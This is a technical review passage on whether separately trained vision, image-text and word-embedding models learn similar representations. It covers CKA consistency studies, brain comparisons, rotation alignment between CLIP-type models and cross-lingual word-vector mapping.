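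Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs contain many clues, including the background, so a model can recognize the object in several ways. It has fewer ways to tell one flower from another. Huh and colleagues' claim that better models have more similar representations may therefore hold only for some kinds of images.

### How Ciernik and colleagues measured consistency

In this survey, Ciernik and colleagues mainly asked whether models that resemble each other on one set of images also do so on another. All 64 models were trained on collections at least as large as the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set. Of the 23 evaluation sets, ten had varied everyday subjects, six had a single kind of subject, four came from specialized fields such as medicine and satellite imaging, and three tested structure, such as texture. The researchers grouped the models in four ways.

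| Attribute | Number of models in each group |
|---|---|
| Training objective | 14 image-text, 20 self-supervised, 30 supervised |
| Training data | 37 ImageNet-1k, 9 ImageNet-21k, 11 large collections, 7 very large collections |
| Architecture | 24 convolutional networks, 40 transformers |
| Parameters | 32 under 100 million, 14 from 100 to 200 million, 8 from 200 to 400 million, 10 above 400 million |

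Supervised models learn from class labels, image-text models from captions, and self-supervised models from images alone. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

For each evaluation set, Ciernik and colleagues calculated linear CKA for every pair of models, which gives 2,016 values for 64 models. They used at most 10,000 images per set, which was enough for stable values. If $s_A$ is the list of values for evaluation set $A$ and $s_B$ the list for set $B$, the consistency is their Pearson correlation,

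$$\rho(s_A,s_B)=\mathrm{corr}(s_A,s_B).$$

The correlation between two evaluation sets is high when the pairs of models that are most similar on one set are also the most similar on the other. It averaged 0.756 over all 253 pairs of evaluation sets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The relative similarities were therefore fairly stable, although the CKA values themselves could change considerably. For example, supervised models were very similar to one another on Pets but much less so on ImageNet.

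The training objective affected consistency more than architecture or model size did. Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, both among themselves and with other models. Similarities between image-text and supervised models were the least consistent.

### Stable similarity and high similarity

Consistency doesn't measure how similar the models' representations are. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one evaluation set and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on another. The consistency is a perfect 1, although the models in the first pair have little in common on either set. Now suppose three other pairs score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on the first set and 0.91, 0.92 and 0.89 on the second. The models in each pair are very similar on both sets, but the consistency is −0.65 because the pairs' scores differ only slightly and their order changes between sets.

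The survey found that image-text models had the most similar representations overall, whereas self-supervised models had less similar representations but more consistent relations with one another.

Ciernik and colleagues offer possible explanations. Supervised and image-text models may learn features tied to the categories in their labels and captions, and these may not carry over to other images. Self-supervised models have no such categories to learn, so their features may suit a wider range of images. The choice of layer could also matter, because the researchers took the representation from a pooling layer for many of the self-supervised models, and this layer may be further removed from the training task than the layers they used for the other models.

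Their remaining explanation is that the self-supervised models had very different training tasks, including contrastive learning, reconstructing hidden parts of an image, solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting rotations. If some pairs of models are always similar and others always different, their ranking by similarity is easy to preserve. Image-text models have much more uniform objectives, so small changes can reorder the pairs. The high consistency of self-supervised models may therefore come partly from the variety of their training tasks.

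Ciernik and colleagues also checked six individual models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three types of objective. They measured how consistently each model resembled the models in each group. For all six, similarity to the self-supervised models was the most consistent, so architecture and size are unlikely to explain the result. The variety within the self-supervised group could still explain it, because that group was just as varied in this check as before.

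The ranking also depended partly on the similarity measure. With a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby images, pairs of supervised models became more consistent than pairs of image-text models, but the training objective remained the most important factor.

### Training data as a factor

The survey can't cleanly separate the effect of training data from that of the objective. None of the image-text models was trained on ImageNet, all the models trained on very large collections were image-text models, and all those trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised. Similarities between ImageNet-21k models and models trained on larger collections were relatively inconsistent, but Ciernik and colleagues caution that the objective could be the cause.

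The self-supervised models' training data varied even less. Sixteen of the 20 models were trained on ImageNet-1k, and the other four were versions of DINOv2, all trained on one collection of 142 million images. Their consistent similarities therefore provide little evidence about how contrastive encoders respond to different training collections.

Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the size of the training set matters less than the objective when the collections are large and diverse. In a more controlled test of content, they compared ImageNet and Places365 versions of four convolutional architectures. Similarities among the Places365 models were more consistent than those among the ImageNet models. The researchers suggest that a narrower collection allows fewer solutions.

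This result is tentative because four models form only six pairs, and one unusual pair can easily distort a correlation over six values. All eight models were supervised. The test measured consistency, so it does not show whether a network trained on ImageNet was similar to its counterpart trained on Places365.

The image-text models in the survey are more relevant to contrastive learning, since most were CLIP models or close relatives. They were trained on several web collections, and their high CKA values show that different web collections can lead to similar representations. But these collections all cover a wide range of subjects, so they may differ from one another much less than photographs of animals differ from satellite images.

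### Contrastive and reconstructive encoders

Encoders trained on the same collection may still differ if one is contrastive and the other reconstructive. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, so it benefits from keeping details such as exact colors. The augmentations in contrastive learning tend to make an encoder discard these details. Ciernik and colleagues included three masked autoencoders but analyzed them together with the contrastive models, so their group results don't isolate this difference.

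Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, including classification, contrastive learning, solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting rotations. They broke each layer's activity into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance they explain. They then used linear regression to predict each component from the activity of each of the other networks, and scored the component by the median correlation.

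Most of the 43,132 components were specific to one network, but the other networks could predict a small subset very well. Contrastive encoders may therefore share a small set of dimensions with networks trained on other tasks, even if most differ. Chen and Bonner expected the shared components to have high variance. CKA gives high-variance components more weight, so two networks could have a high CKA while most of their components have no close match.

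Konkle and Alvarez report that, in a 2021 study by Zhuang and colleagues, contrastive models predicted the responses of individual neurons in three visual areas of the monkey brain about as well as supervised models did. They did better than models trained to estimate color or depth, a model that predicts the next video frame, and an autoencoder. The models' representations must therefore have differed in ways that affected these predictions, but the results do not show how similar the representations were to one another.

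### Comparisons with the brain

The closest approach to a controlled test of image content is a neuroscience study. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) used the same contrastive method to train encoders on different image collections, then compared each encoder with human brain recordings. The method makes five augmented versions of each image and moves their representations toward their average and away from the stored representations of 4,096 recent images.

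Konkle and Alvarez trained new encoders, all with a modified AlexNet architecture, on two collections of object photographs (ImageNet and OpenImages), on scenes, on faces, and on two mixtures of objects, scenes, and faces. One mixture had as many images per training pass as ImageNet, and the other had three times as many. To compare the encoders with the brain, they used brain activity measured while participants viewed eight items, each in five orientations, and a separate set of 72 inanimate objects. They predicted this activity from weighted combinations of each network's units, then checked whether the predicted distances between images matched the measured ones.

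Changing the training images had little effect on how well the encoders matched brain activity. The correlation with brain activity differed from that of the ImageNet encoder by less than 0.044 on average, with changes ranging from −0.202 to +0.040. The clearest exception was the encoder trained only on faces, which matched brain activity less well for the items shown in different orientations. But it matched responses to the 72 objects as well as the ImageNet encoder did in the most advanced visual region examined. Konkle and Alvarez conclude that most natural images contain the relationships needed to capture these brain responses.

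*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks to predict brain responses after removing a brain region's preferred category, such as faces, from the training images. Most of the networks still responded selectively to that category. Features learned from one image collection can therefore sometimes respond to content missing from it, although these networks were not contrastive.

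Two encoders can resemble the brain equally well without resembling each other. If their distance patterns have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the pattern in the brain, their correlation with each other can be as low as

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

When both correlations are 0.6, this lower limit is −0.28, so the encoders need not agree at all. When both are 0.9, the limit rises to 0.62. For the inanimate objects, Konkle and Alvarez's original ImageNet encoders explained only 32 percent of the explainable variance in the most advanced region, so encoders could still differ greatly from one another.

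Weighting the units separately for each network may also hide differences between encoders. With this method, even untrained networks matched early visual areas well, and Konkle and Alvarez acknowledge that it may be too flexible. The measure was also insensitive to large differences in accuracy. Across a wider set of models, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 26 to 73 percent, but the more accurate models did not match the brain more closely for the inanimate objects.

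Collections that differ more from everyday photographs may have a larger effect. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture, each on ten million images. One version learned from everyday photographs, one from microscope images of cells, and one from satellite images. The researchers compared the networks' representations of everyday photographs with two kinds of brain recording.

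The type of training image affected all three of their measures of similarity to the brain. The largest models trained on the most everyday photographs scored highest. This seems to conflict with Konkle and Alvarez's result. One reason may be that photographs of objects and photographs of scenes resemble each other much more than either resembles images of cells. The two studies also used different training methods and measures, which may explain some of the difference.

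Ciernik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues as evidence that training data may affect representational similarity more than architecture, objective or similarity measure. Conwell and colleagues also compared models with brain recordings. Their conclusion could be compatible with the small effects Konkle and Alvarez found if changing the architecture or objective has even smaller effects.

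### The missing direct comparison

Huh and colleagues surveyed vision models, including many pairs trained on different image collections, but they analyzed the models by performance, not by training collection. An encoder trained on artificial patterns may differ from one trained on photographs because its images had different content or because it learned less from them.

Other comparisons do not isolate the effect of the image collection. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) studied 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet-1k so that differences in training data would not affect the results. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a next step, which is to vary the image collection while holding the architecture and contrastive objective constant.

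Researchers could test convergence directly by training several encoders with different seeds on each collection. They could then check, on images from every collection, whether encoders trained on different collections produce less similar representations than encoders trained on the same one.

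## Image-text models trained on different web collections

Comparisons of models trained on web images and their captions come closer to a direct test. Gupta and colleagues, whose theorem on selective datasets compares ideal scores, also compared released models from different developers. They tested whether a single rotation maps one model's vectors onto another's, and whether the same rotation works for both images and text.

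### Three pairs of models

The first pair is the most informative about training data, because both models are CLIPs with the same architecture, ViT-B/32. OpenAI trained one on its own unreleased collection, and the other was trained on LAION-400M. In the other two pairs, the models differ in more than their training data. One compares OpenAI's larger CLIP, ViT-L/14, with SigLIP, and the other compares it with FLAVA, a Meta model that combines contrastive learning with tasks such as filling in hidden words.

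The tests used five labeled image sets: Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cats and dogs), CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (objects), STL10 (ten classes) and DTD (47 kinds of texture). For text, Gupta and colleagues put each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet". They fitted the rotation in four steps:

1. Encode the training images with both models and scale every vector to length one.
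2. Subtract each model's average image vector from its image vectors.
3. Use the Procrustes method to find the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that best maps the first model's centered vectors onto the second's.
4. Convert a new vector $z$ by subtracting the first model's mean $\mu$, applying $Q$ and adding the second model's mean $\tilde\mu$:

$$z\ \mapsto\ Q(z-\mu)+\tilde\mu .$$

To convert text, they replaced the image means with the models' average text vectors but kept the same $Q$, which they had fitted without any text. If the second model has more dimensions, $Q$ is rectangular but still preserves lengths and angles.

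### What one rotation aligned

Fitting a rotation on images raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image from near zero to about 0.8–0.9, an angle of 26 to 37 degrees. The same rotation raised the cosine between matching text vectors from near zero to about 0.6–0.8. After rotation, the first model's vector for a class prompt was usually closest to the second model's vector for the same class, while before it such matches were close to chance.

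Fitting the rotation required few images. On Oxford Pets, accuracy leveled off once the fit included 10 to 15 of the 37 classes, or about 800 to 1,200 images, and the rotation also worked for the remaining classes. A rotation fitted on Oxford Pets worked on Caltech-101, and vice versa. For this test, Gupta and colleagues recalculated the means on the new dataset, so they reused only the rotation, not the shift.

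Converting vectors from model A to model B and then to model C with two chained rotations worked almost as well as using a single rotation fitted directly from A to C.

Two of the other checks would succeed even if the models had little in common. In one, the researchers converted both the image and prompt vectors from the first model and then classified the images. Any rotation preserves inner products, so without the mean adjustment the accuracy would be exactly the first model's own. The adjustment changed the results only modestly. In the other check, they converted vectors to the second model's space and back, fitting each map on a random 95 percent of the training pairs. Two such samples share at least 90 percent of the full set, so the return map will almost certainly undo the first.

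Fitting the rotation on text instead of images gave weaker image alignment. Oxford Pets has only one prompt for each of its 37 classes, and 37 centered vectors span at most 36 directions. In a 512-dimensional space, the fit leaves the rotation undetermined in at least 476 directions.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the test on two OpenAI models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which were probably trained on the same data. Alignment carried over from images to text consistently better for this pair than for models trained on different collections. The LAION pair had the same architecture but different collections, so a different collection seems to reduce agreement more than this change of architecture does. However, none of the pairs differs only in random seed, so the results do not show how much of the remaining mismatch comes from the data.

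### The gap between image and text vectors

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that models such as CLIP place images and text in separate regions of the embedding space. The paper attributes this modality gap to the models' initialization combined with contrastive training. The gap can persist under the contrastive loss because an image only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, and can still be far from all of them. The text result is therefore not a trivial consequence of each image having nearly the same vector as its caption.

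When Gupta and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text vectors to close the gap between them, classification accuracy fell significantly. They argue that because of this gap, a map that fits the images could behave arbitrarily on text.

This risk is greatest for flexible, nonlinear maps. If the training images vary in every direction, they determine a rotation everywhere, including in the region that contains the text. That rotation could still be wrong for text, which is what the experiment tested.

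### Why matching scores force a rotation

The two models' image-text scores are similar even before any fit, and Gupta and colleagues prove that exact agreement on these scores would imply a shared rotation. Let $f$ and $g$ be the first model's image and text encoders, and $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ the second's, all with $d$ dimensions. Choose $d$ captions as anchors, and suppose that every image has the same score with each anchor in both models. With the anchors' vectors as the columns of $G$ and $\tilde G$, this means

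$$G^\top f(x)=\tilde G^\top\tilde f(x).$$

If $\tilde G$ is invertible, then $\tilde f(x)=Af(x)$ for every image, where $A=\tilde G^{-\top}G^\top$. The argument resembles Roeder and colleagues' proof but uses scores instead of probabilities.

The text encoders follow from a second set of anchors. Choose $d$ images $\bar x_j$ whose vectors span the space, and suppose that their scores with every caption $y$ also match. Then

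$$\langle f(\bar x_j),g(y)\rangle=\langle Af(\bar x_j),\tilde g(y)\rangle=\langle f(\bar x_j),A^\top\tilde g(y)\rangle .$$

Since this holds for vectors that span the space, $g(y)=A^\top\tilde g(y)$, so $\tilde g(y)=A^{-\top}g(y)$. At this stage, the image map $A$ and the text map $A^{-\top}$ can differ. If $A$ stretches the image vectors threefold along some axis, the text vectors must shrink by the same factor along it to keep the scores the same.

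Both models' image vectors have length one, which rules out such stretching if the images are varied enough. Unit length means that $\lVert Af(x)\rVert=1$ for every image $x$, which is equivalent to $f(x)^\top Mf(x)=0$, where $M=A^\top A-I$. The images are varied enough if $M=0$ is the only symmetric matrix that satisfies this equation for all of them. Then $A^\top A=I$, so $A$ is orthogonal and $A^{-\top}=A$, which means the same rotation applies to images and text.

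The proof needs a varied set of at least $d(d+1)/2$ image vectors, because a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix has that many free entries. In two dimensions, the minimum is three. If the only image vectors were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a map could tilt them toward each other, changing the angle between them while keeping both at length one. A third image vector halfway between them rules out this map, because the tilt would make the third vector longer.

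For 512 dimensions, the condition requires at least 131,328 images, so Oxford Pets, with 7,349 in total, cannot satisfy it alone. The phrase "small anchor set" can also mislead, because although the theorem requires only 512 anchors of each kind, every image must have matching scores with the text anchors, and every caption with the image anchors.

The exact theorem also requires identical scores, whereas the result for selective datasets guarantees them only up to a constant. A constant difference would add the same shift to every converted image vector. Smaller, irregular differences can do more damage. If the scores differ by at most $\epsilon$, some linear map brings each image vector to within

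$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde G)}\,\epsilon$$

of its counterpart, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. It is small when the text anchors barely vary in some direction. With 512 dimensions, a smallest singular value of 0.1 and scores that agree to within 0.01, the bound is about 2.3. Two points on the unit sphere are never more than 2 apart, so the guarantee would be empty. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a shared rotation than the theorem is.

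The theorem helps explain why maps more flexible than a rotation did worse. Gupta and colleagues also fitted an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network to the images. Both matched the images more closely than the rotation but gave lower accuracy when the second model's images were classified with converted prompts. If the best image map stretches an axis threefold, the matching text map should shrink it threefold. Applying the image map to text would therefore leave that axis nine times too long. A rotation avoids this error because its image and text versions are identical.

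However, the paper is inconsistent about the cosine between text vectors. In the main results on Oxford Pets, the rotation has the highest value, but an appendix describes higher values for the flexible maps.

### How much the means contribute

The mean adjustment makes the cosines look more impressive than they are. A map that returned the second model's average text vector, $\tilde\mu$, for every input would have an average cosine with that model's text vectors equal to the length of $\tilde\mu$. Prompts that differ only in the name of a breed are likely to have similar vectors. If the average cosine between the second model's own prompts were 0.64, $\tilde\mu$ would have length 0.8, and the constant map would score 0.8. Gupta and colleagues compare their cosines with the near-zero values before the fit, not with a constant map.

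Class retrieval is a better test, since a constant vector cannot pick out the right breed. Retrieval also depends little on the means. When the researchers applied the rotation to the uncentered vectors, the cosines fell considerably, but retrieval and classification accuracy stayed broadly similar. The evidence for a shared rotation therefore comes mainly from the class-level results.

Subtracting separate means from images and text also weakens two practical claims. It removes the main offset between the image and text regions, so the centered test does not show that the rotation alone bridges the modality gap. Adjusting the text also requires encoding text with the second model to calculate its average text vector. Only the version without centering avoids this step entirely.

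Gupta and colleagues describe image-text scores as well preserved across CLIP models but image-image scores as poorly preserved. This is puzzling because an exact rotation would preserve both. The means might also seem to explain this discrepancy.

A mean shift cannot account for this pattern, because exact alignment with separate shifts for images and text would produce the opposite one. If a rotation followed by a shift matched the two models' image vectors exactly, the distances between images would be the same in both models. The image-image cosines would then be the same too, since the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. The image-text cosines could differ, because images and text would shift by different amounts.

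A more likely explanation is that the training loss compares images with captions, not with other images. It therefore barely constrains how a model represents visual details that captions leave out, such as the exact lighting or framing. Two models could represent these details differently and still give similar image-text scores. One model might also spread its image embeddings more widely than the other, which would change the image-image cosines even if their order stayed the same.

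It is also unclear what the researchers compared, because the paper defines the image-image score in two different ways. The main text defines it within a single model. The caption of the relevant figure defines it as an inner product between vectors from two different models, and such products are near zero before alignment, even for models that differ by an exact rotation.

### LAION's filter was OpenAI's CLIP

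The two ViT-B/32 models are not fully independent, because LAION-400M was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP model. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the filter kept only pairs whose image and text vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.3.

Hong and colleagues audited a similar filter, which keeps the top 30 percent of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries and to exclude data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. The researchers think their findings may also apply to LAION-400M.

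Such a filter can change the interaction terms, so it probably moves the LAION model's ideal scores closer to those of OpenAI's CLIP. Part of the agreement between the two models may therefore come from the filter.

Hong and colleagues contrast the LAION models, which rely on OpenAI's original CLIP to filter their data, with a CLIP that Xu and colleagues trained on a collection rebuilt from OpenAI's search terms. This filtering is unlikely to fully explain why the LAION models' representations resemble those of OpenAI's CLIP, since a rotation also aligned OpenAI's CLIP with SigLIP and FLAVA. Xu and colleagues' model might be a better one to compare with OpenAI's, but its data were chosen to resemble OpenAI's, so the two would not be fully independent.

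### Finding individual images and captions

Gupta and colleagues evaluated their rotation mostly by class. Matching a photograph of a beagle to any other beagle counted as a success, so the rotation could score well even if the models arranged individual beagles quite differently. The paper proves that class retrieval can be perfect despite imperfect alignment if the classes are far enough apart relative to the mismatch. It also gives a few examples in which the rotation preserved details such as posture, but acknowledges that it did not establish gains for fine-grained retrieval.

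Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026), in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, provide the closest thing to a replication, on this harder task. They used three CLIP models and two generations of SigLIP, and fitted rotations on 12,637 images and captions from the Conceptual Captions collection. They then rotated a newer model's queries into an old model's space and used them to search the old model's stored vectors. A search succeeded only if the top result was a correct caption or image for that query.

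The table gives the percentage of successful searches on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, with rotations fitted on text.

| New model → old model | Query | Old model alone | Rotated new queries | New model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 → CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image | 40.6 | 42.9 | 48.7 |
| | Caption | 21.7 | 21.5 | 28.3 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP | Image | 58.1 | 45.5 | 69.3 |
| | Caption | 39.4 | 46.3 | 51.3 |
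| SigLIP2 → CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image | 40.6 | 42.8 | 69.3 |
| | Caption | 21.7 | 23.6 | 51.3 |
| SigLIP → CLIP ViT-H/14 | Image | 59.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| | Caption | 43.1 | 29.9 | 39.4 |

If the two models' embeddings differed only by a rotation, the new model's rotated queries would perform as well as the old model's own queries. Several results are within about two points of this, but others fall far short, such as the drop from 43.1 to 29.9 percent. Rotated SigLIP2 captions retrieved SigLIP's images better than SigLIP's own captions did, so some of the mismatch reflects improvements in the newer model.

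The rotated queries beat the old model in 45 of 90 tests. This slightly understates the agreement because ties count as failures. Ricci and colleagues also fitted their rotations without subtracting means, which may have lowered some scores. Even so, the double-digit drops show that a single rotation misses some of what matters for finding a particular image.

Rotations were most reliable when fitted on text, which seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that text-fitted rotations aligned images less well. The number of texts probably explains the difference, since thousands of varied captions constrain a rotation much better than a few dozen class prompts.

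Ricci and colleagues then blended each rotated query with the old model's query for the same input by moving part of the way along the arc between them. The blended queries beat the old model in 85 of the 90 tests. Simply taking the midpoint gave similar average gains, so most of the improvement seems to come from combining two encoders that make different mistakes.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate vision and language models also agree more on categories than on details. It describes Gupta and colleagues' result as one of several from restricted settings.

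### Upgrading a model without re-encoding everything

Search services often store vectors for millions or billions of items. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) explains that companies sometimes retrain their encoders on fresh data, while the systems that use the vectors may be updated on a different schedule. Replacing the encoder normally means encoding every item again, which is expensive and may be impossible if the originals are gone.

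A rotation is an alternative that takes little compute. The service encodes a few hundred or a few thousand items with both models, fits the rotation $Q$, and uses it to convert each new query before searching the old vectors. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) includes this method among three simple converters for searching an existing database with a new model. The service could instead rotate the stored vectors into the new model's space. This would make them compatible with new queries, but they would keep the old model's geometry and gain none of the new model's finer distinctions.

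A more powerful converter can make retrieval worse if it is trained only to reproduce the old model's vectors. In *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, Byun (2026) trained a small neural network to convert both image and text vectors from newer multimodal language models into the space of CLIP ViT-L/14. With CLIP alone, image queries succeeded 69.8 percent of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. In an upgrade to a model called UniME, a network trained only to reproduce CLIP's vectors lowered this to 63.4 percent. Adding penalties for distorting the new model's distances and angles raised it to 77.8 percent.

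This supports Gupta and colleagues' preference for maps that preserve geometry, although Byun's network is not a rotation. It also suggests that copying the old vectors as closely as possible is the wrong goal when the new model is better, because an upgrade would gain nothing if the two models agreed exactly.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that developers could also combine one model's image encoder with another's text encoder, for example to improve support for other languages. Developers would need to test each combination first, because in the SigLIP results in the table, the same rotation improved results for caption queries but worsened them for image queries.

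Easy conversion also creates a privacy risk. Organizations sometimes keep vectors after deleting the original text or images because they assume the vectors reveal little without the model that produced them. Someone who obtained these vectors, along with the same model's vectors for a set of known images, could fit a rotation that maps them into a public model's space, then compare the stolen vectors with any description. Some methods for text embeddings do not require known examples. Gupta and colleagues recommend treating stored vectors as sensitive data, though they did not test an attack. Their class-level results suggest that an attacker could learn the general subject of an image or text, while Ricci and colleagues' results suggest that identifying the exact item would be less reliable.

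## Text embeddings from different corpora, languages and developers

The oldest test of whether separate training data lead to similar spaces uses word vectors. Since 2013, researchers have trained word vectors on text in different languages and looked for a simple map from one language's space to another's. Sentence encoders from different developers now allow the same test with much larger networks. In both cases, some methods find the map without any matched pairs of vectors.

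### Word vectors as contrastive learning

The skip-gram method pairs nearby words and gives each word two vectors, $w$ for when it is the current word and $c$ for when it is a neighbor, or context. Skip-gram with negative sampling also pairs the current word with $k$ randomly drawn contexts and learns to distinguish real pairs from random ones by their inner product. It is therefore a contrastive learner that classifies each pair separately, like SigLIP.

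Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the ideal scores. Suppose a corpus contains $n$ word-context pairs in total, of which $n_w$ involve the word, $n_c$ involve the context and $n_{wc}$ involve both. Negative sampling will produce this pair about $k\,n_wn_c/n$ times. The best score is the logarithm of the ratio of real to random occurrences:

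$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{n_{wc}\,n}{k\,n_w n_c}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k .$$

For example, a pair might occur 50 times when 10 occurrences would be expected by chance. With $k=5$, training also presents it about 50 times as a negative, so it is about equally likely to be a positive or a negative, and the ideal score is 0. This score is the PMI, $\log 5$, minus the shift, $\log k = \log 5$.

Huh and colleagues' argument about one world recorded in two ways therefore also applies to languages. If every English word had exactly one Spanish translation, and every pair of English words occurred together as often as their translations did, the two languages would have the same PMI table.

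In practice, word vectors only approximate this table. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from English Wikipedia, so the table has about 36 billion entries. With $k=1$, the training objective was 31.4 percent away from its optimum for 100-dimensional vectors and 7.4 percent away for 1,000-dimensional vectors. The vectors of rare words are the least precise. Even an exact factorization determines the word vectors only up to a linear map.

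### One linear map between two languages

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, tested for such a map. They trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text, mostly with CBOW, a relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its combined neighbors. They then translated the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with Google Translate and fitted the matrix $W$ that minimizes

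$$\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-z_i\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a word's vector and $z_i$ is the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they applied $W$ and looked for the nearest vector in the other language.

For the next 1,000 most frequent words, the nearest vector was the right translation 33 percent of the time from English to Spanish and 27 percent of the time from English to Czech. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling was right 13 and 5 percent of the time, respectively. With several billion words of news text in each language, accuracy for Spanish rose to 53 percent, and the right word was among the five nearest 75 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower for Vietnamese, at 10 percent from English to Vietnamese and 24 percent from Vietnamese to English.

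These figures understate the agreement because any synonym counted as an error. For example, the three English words nearest to the Spanish word *imperio* were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny", but the dictionary translation was "empire".

However, the maps were far from rotations. The best results from English to Spanish came from 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones, so the map discarded at least 600 directions. The experiment shows that the two spaces contain much of the same information in linear form, but not that they have the same shape.

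### Alignment without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, restricted the map to be nearly orthogonal and found it without a dictionary. They used 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, an extension of skip-gram that also uses parts of words, trained on each language's Wikipedia. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the map against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell mapped vectors of one language from real vectors of the other. The map improves by making the two clouds of points harder to tell apart.
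2. Take frequent words that are now each other's nearest neighbors as a provisional dictionary, and refit the map to them with the Procrustes method.
3. Look up translations with a corrected similarity, $2\cos(Wx,y)-r(Wx)-r(y)$, where $r$ is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the other language. The correction matters because some vectors, called hubs, are close to a great many others.

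This can work only if the clouds have a distinctive shape. No method could align the square from the four-point example without known pairs, because the square looks the same after a quarter turn even though every point is in the wrong place. Successful alignment without pairs is therefore stronger evidence of shared geometry than a good fit to known pairs.

The table shows how often the nearest of 200,000 candidate words was a correct translation. The supervised version fitted a rotation to 5,000 known word pairs.

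| From English to | With a dictionary (%) | Without a dictionary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |

For the European languages other than Russian, the search without a dictionary did about as well as the fit to known pairs.

Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same subjects, which probably helped. On English and Italian, the supervised version's accuracy rose by 18.8 points, mostly because of a switch from general web text to Wikipedia. The accompanying change of algorithm contributed only about two points.

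Conneau and colleagues also aligned English with English, which removes language as a factor. Vectors trained on the same corpus aligned perfectly when only the seed differed, and generally did so when the algorithm differed. Vectors from Wikipedia and from Gigaword, a collection of news text, aligned less well, especially for rare words, and changing both the corpus and the algorithm could make alignment even worse. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of corpora available, and it shows that the choice of corpus affects alignment far more than the seed does.

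### Distant languages and mismatched corpora

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method on languages with more complex word forms. They compared it with a simple alternative whose starting dictionary is the words spelled identically in both languages. The last column of the table measures how much the nearest-neighbor graphs of small sets of words differ from the graphs of their translations. A value of 0 means that the measure detects no difference.

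| Language pair | No starting dictionary (%) | Identical words as a start (%) | Graph difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
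| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |

Accuracy without a starting dictionary fell as the neighbor graphs became less alike, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.89, though over only eight language pairs. Even for languages as close as English and German, the neighbor graph of the ten most frequent English nouns differed in structure from that of their German translations.

But two spaces that score zero can still have something in common. With identical words as a starting point, Greek reached 43 percent, more than Turkish did. Without them, about one in ten runs for Greek, Finnish and Estonian did as well as Turkish, so a map did exist but the adversarial search usually failed to find it.

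Later work on the search supports this reading. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) attributes 0 percent accuracy on language pairs such as English and Japanese to a starting map that was too poor for the refinement step to improve. The review *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes another unsupervised method that consistently aligns even English and Finnish.

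Mismatched corpora caused similar failures. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on 1.1 million sentences each from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish aligned well when both corpora came from the same domain, but accuracy was close to zero when the domains differed. Starting the search from words spelled the same in both languages again gave decent results in many of these cases. Training English with skip-gram and Spanish with CBOW also lowered accuracy from 81.9 percent to zero. However, Conneau and colleagues could align vectors from different algorithms when the corpus was the same. The search seems to work better when the vectors differ in one way than when they differ in two.

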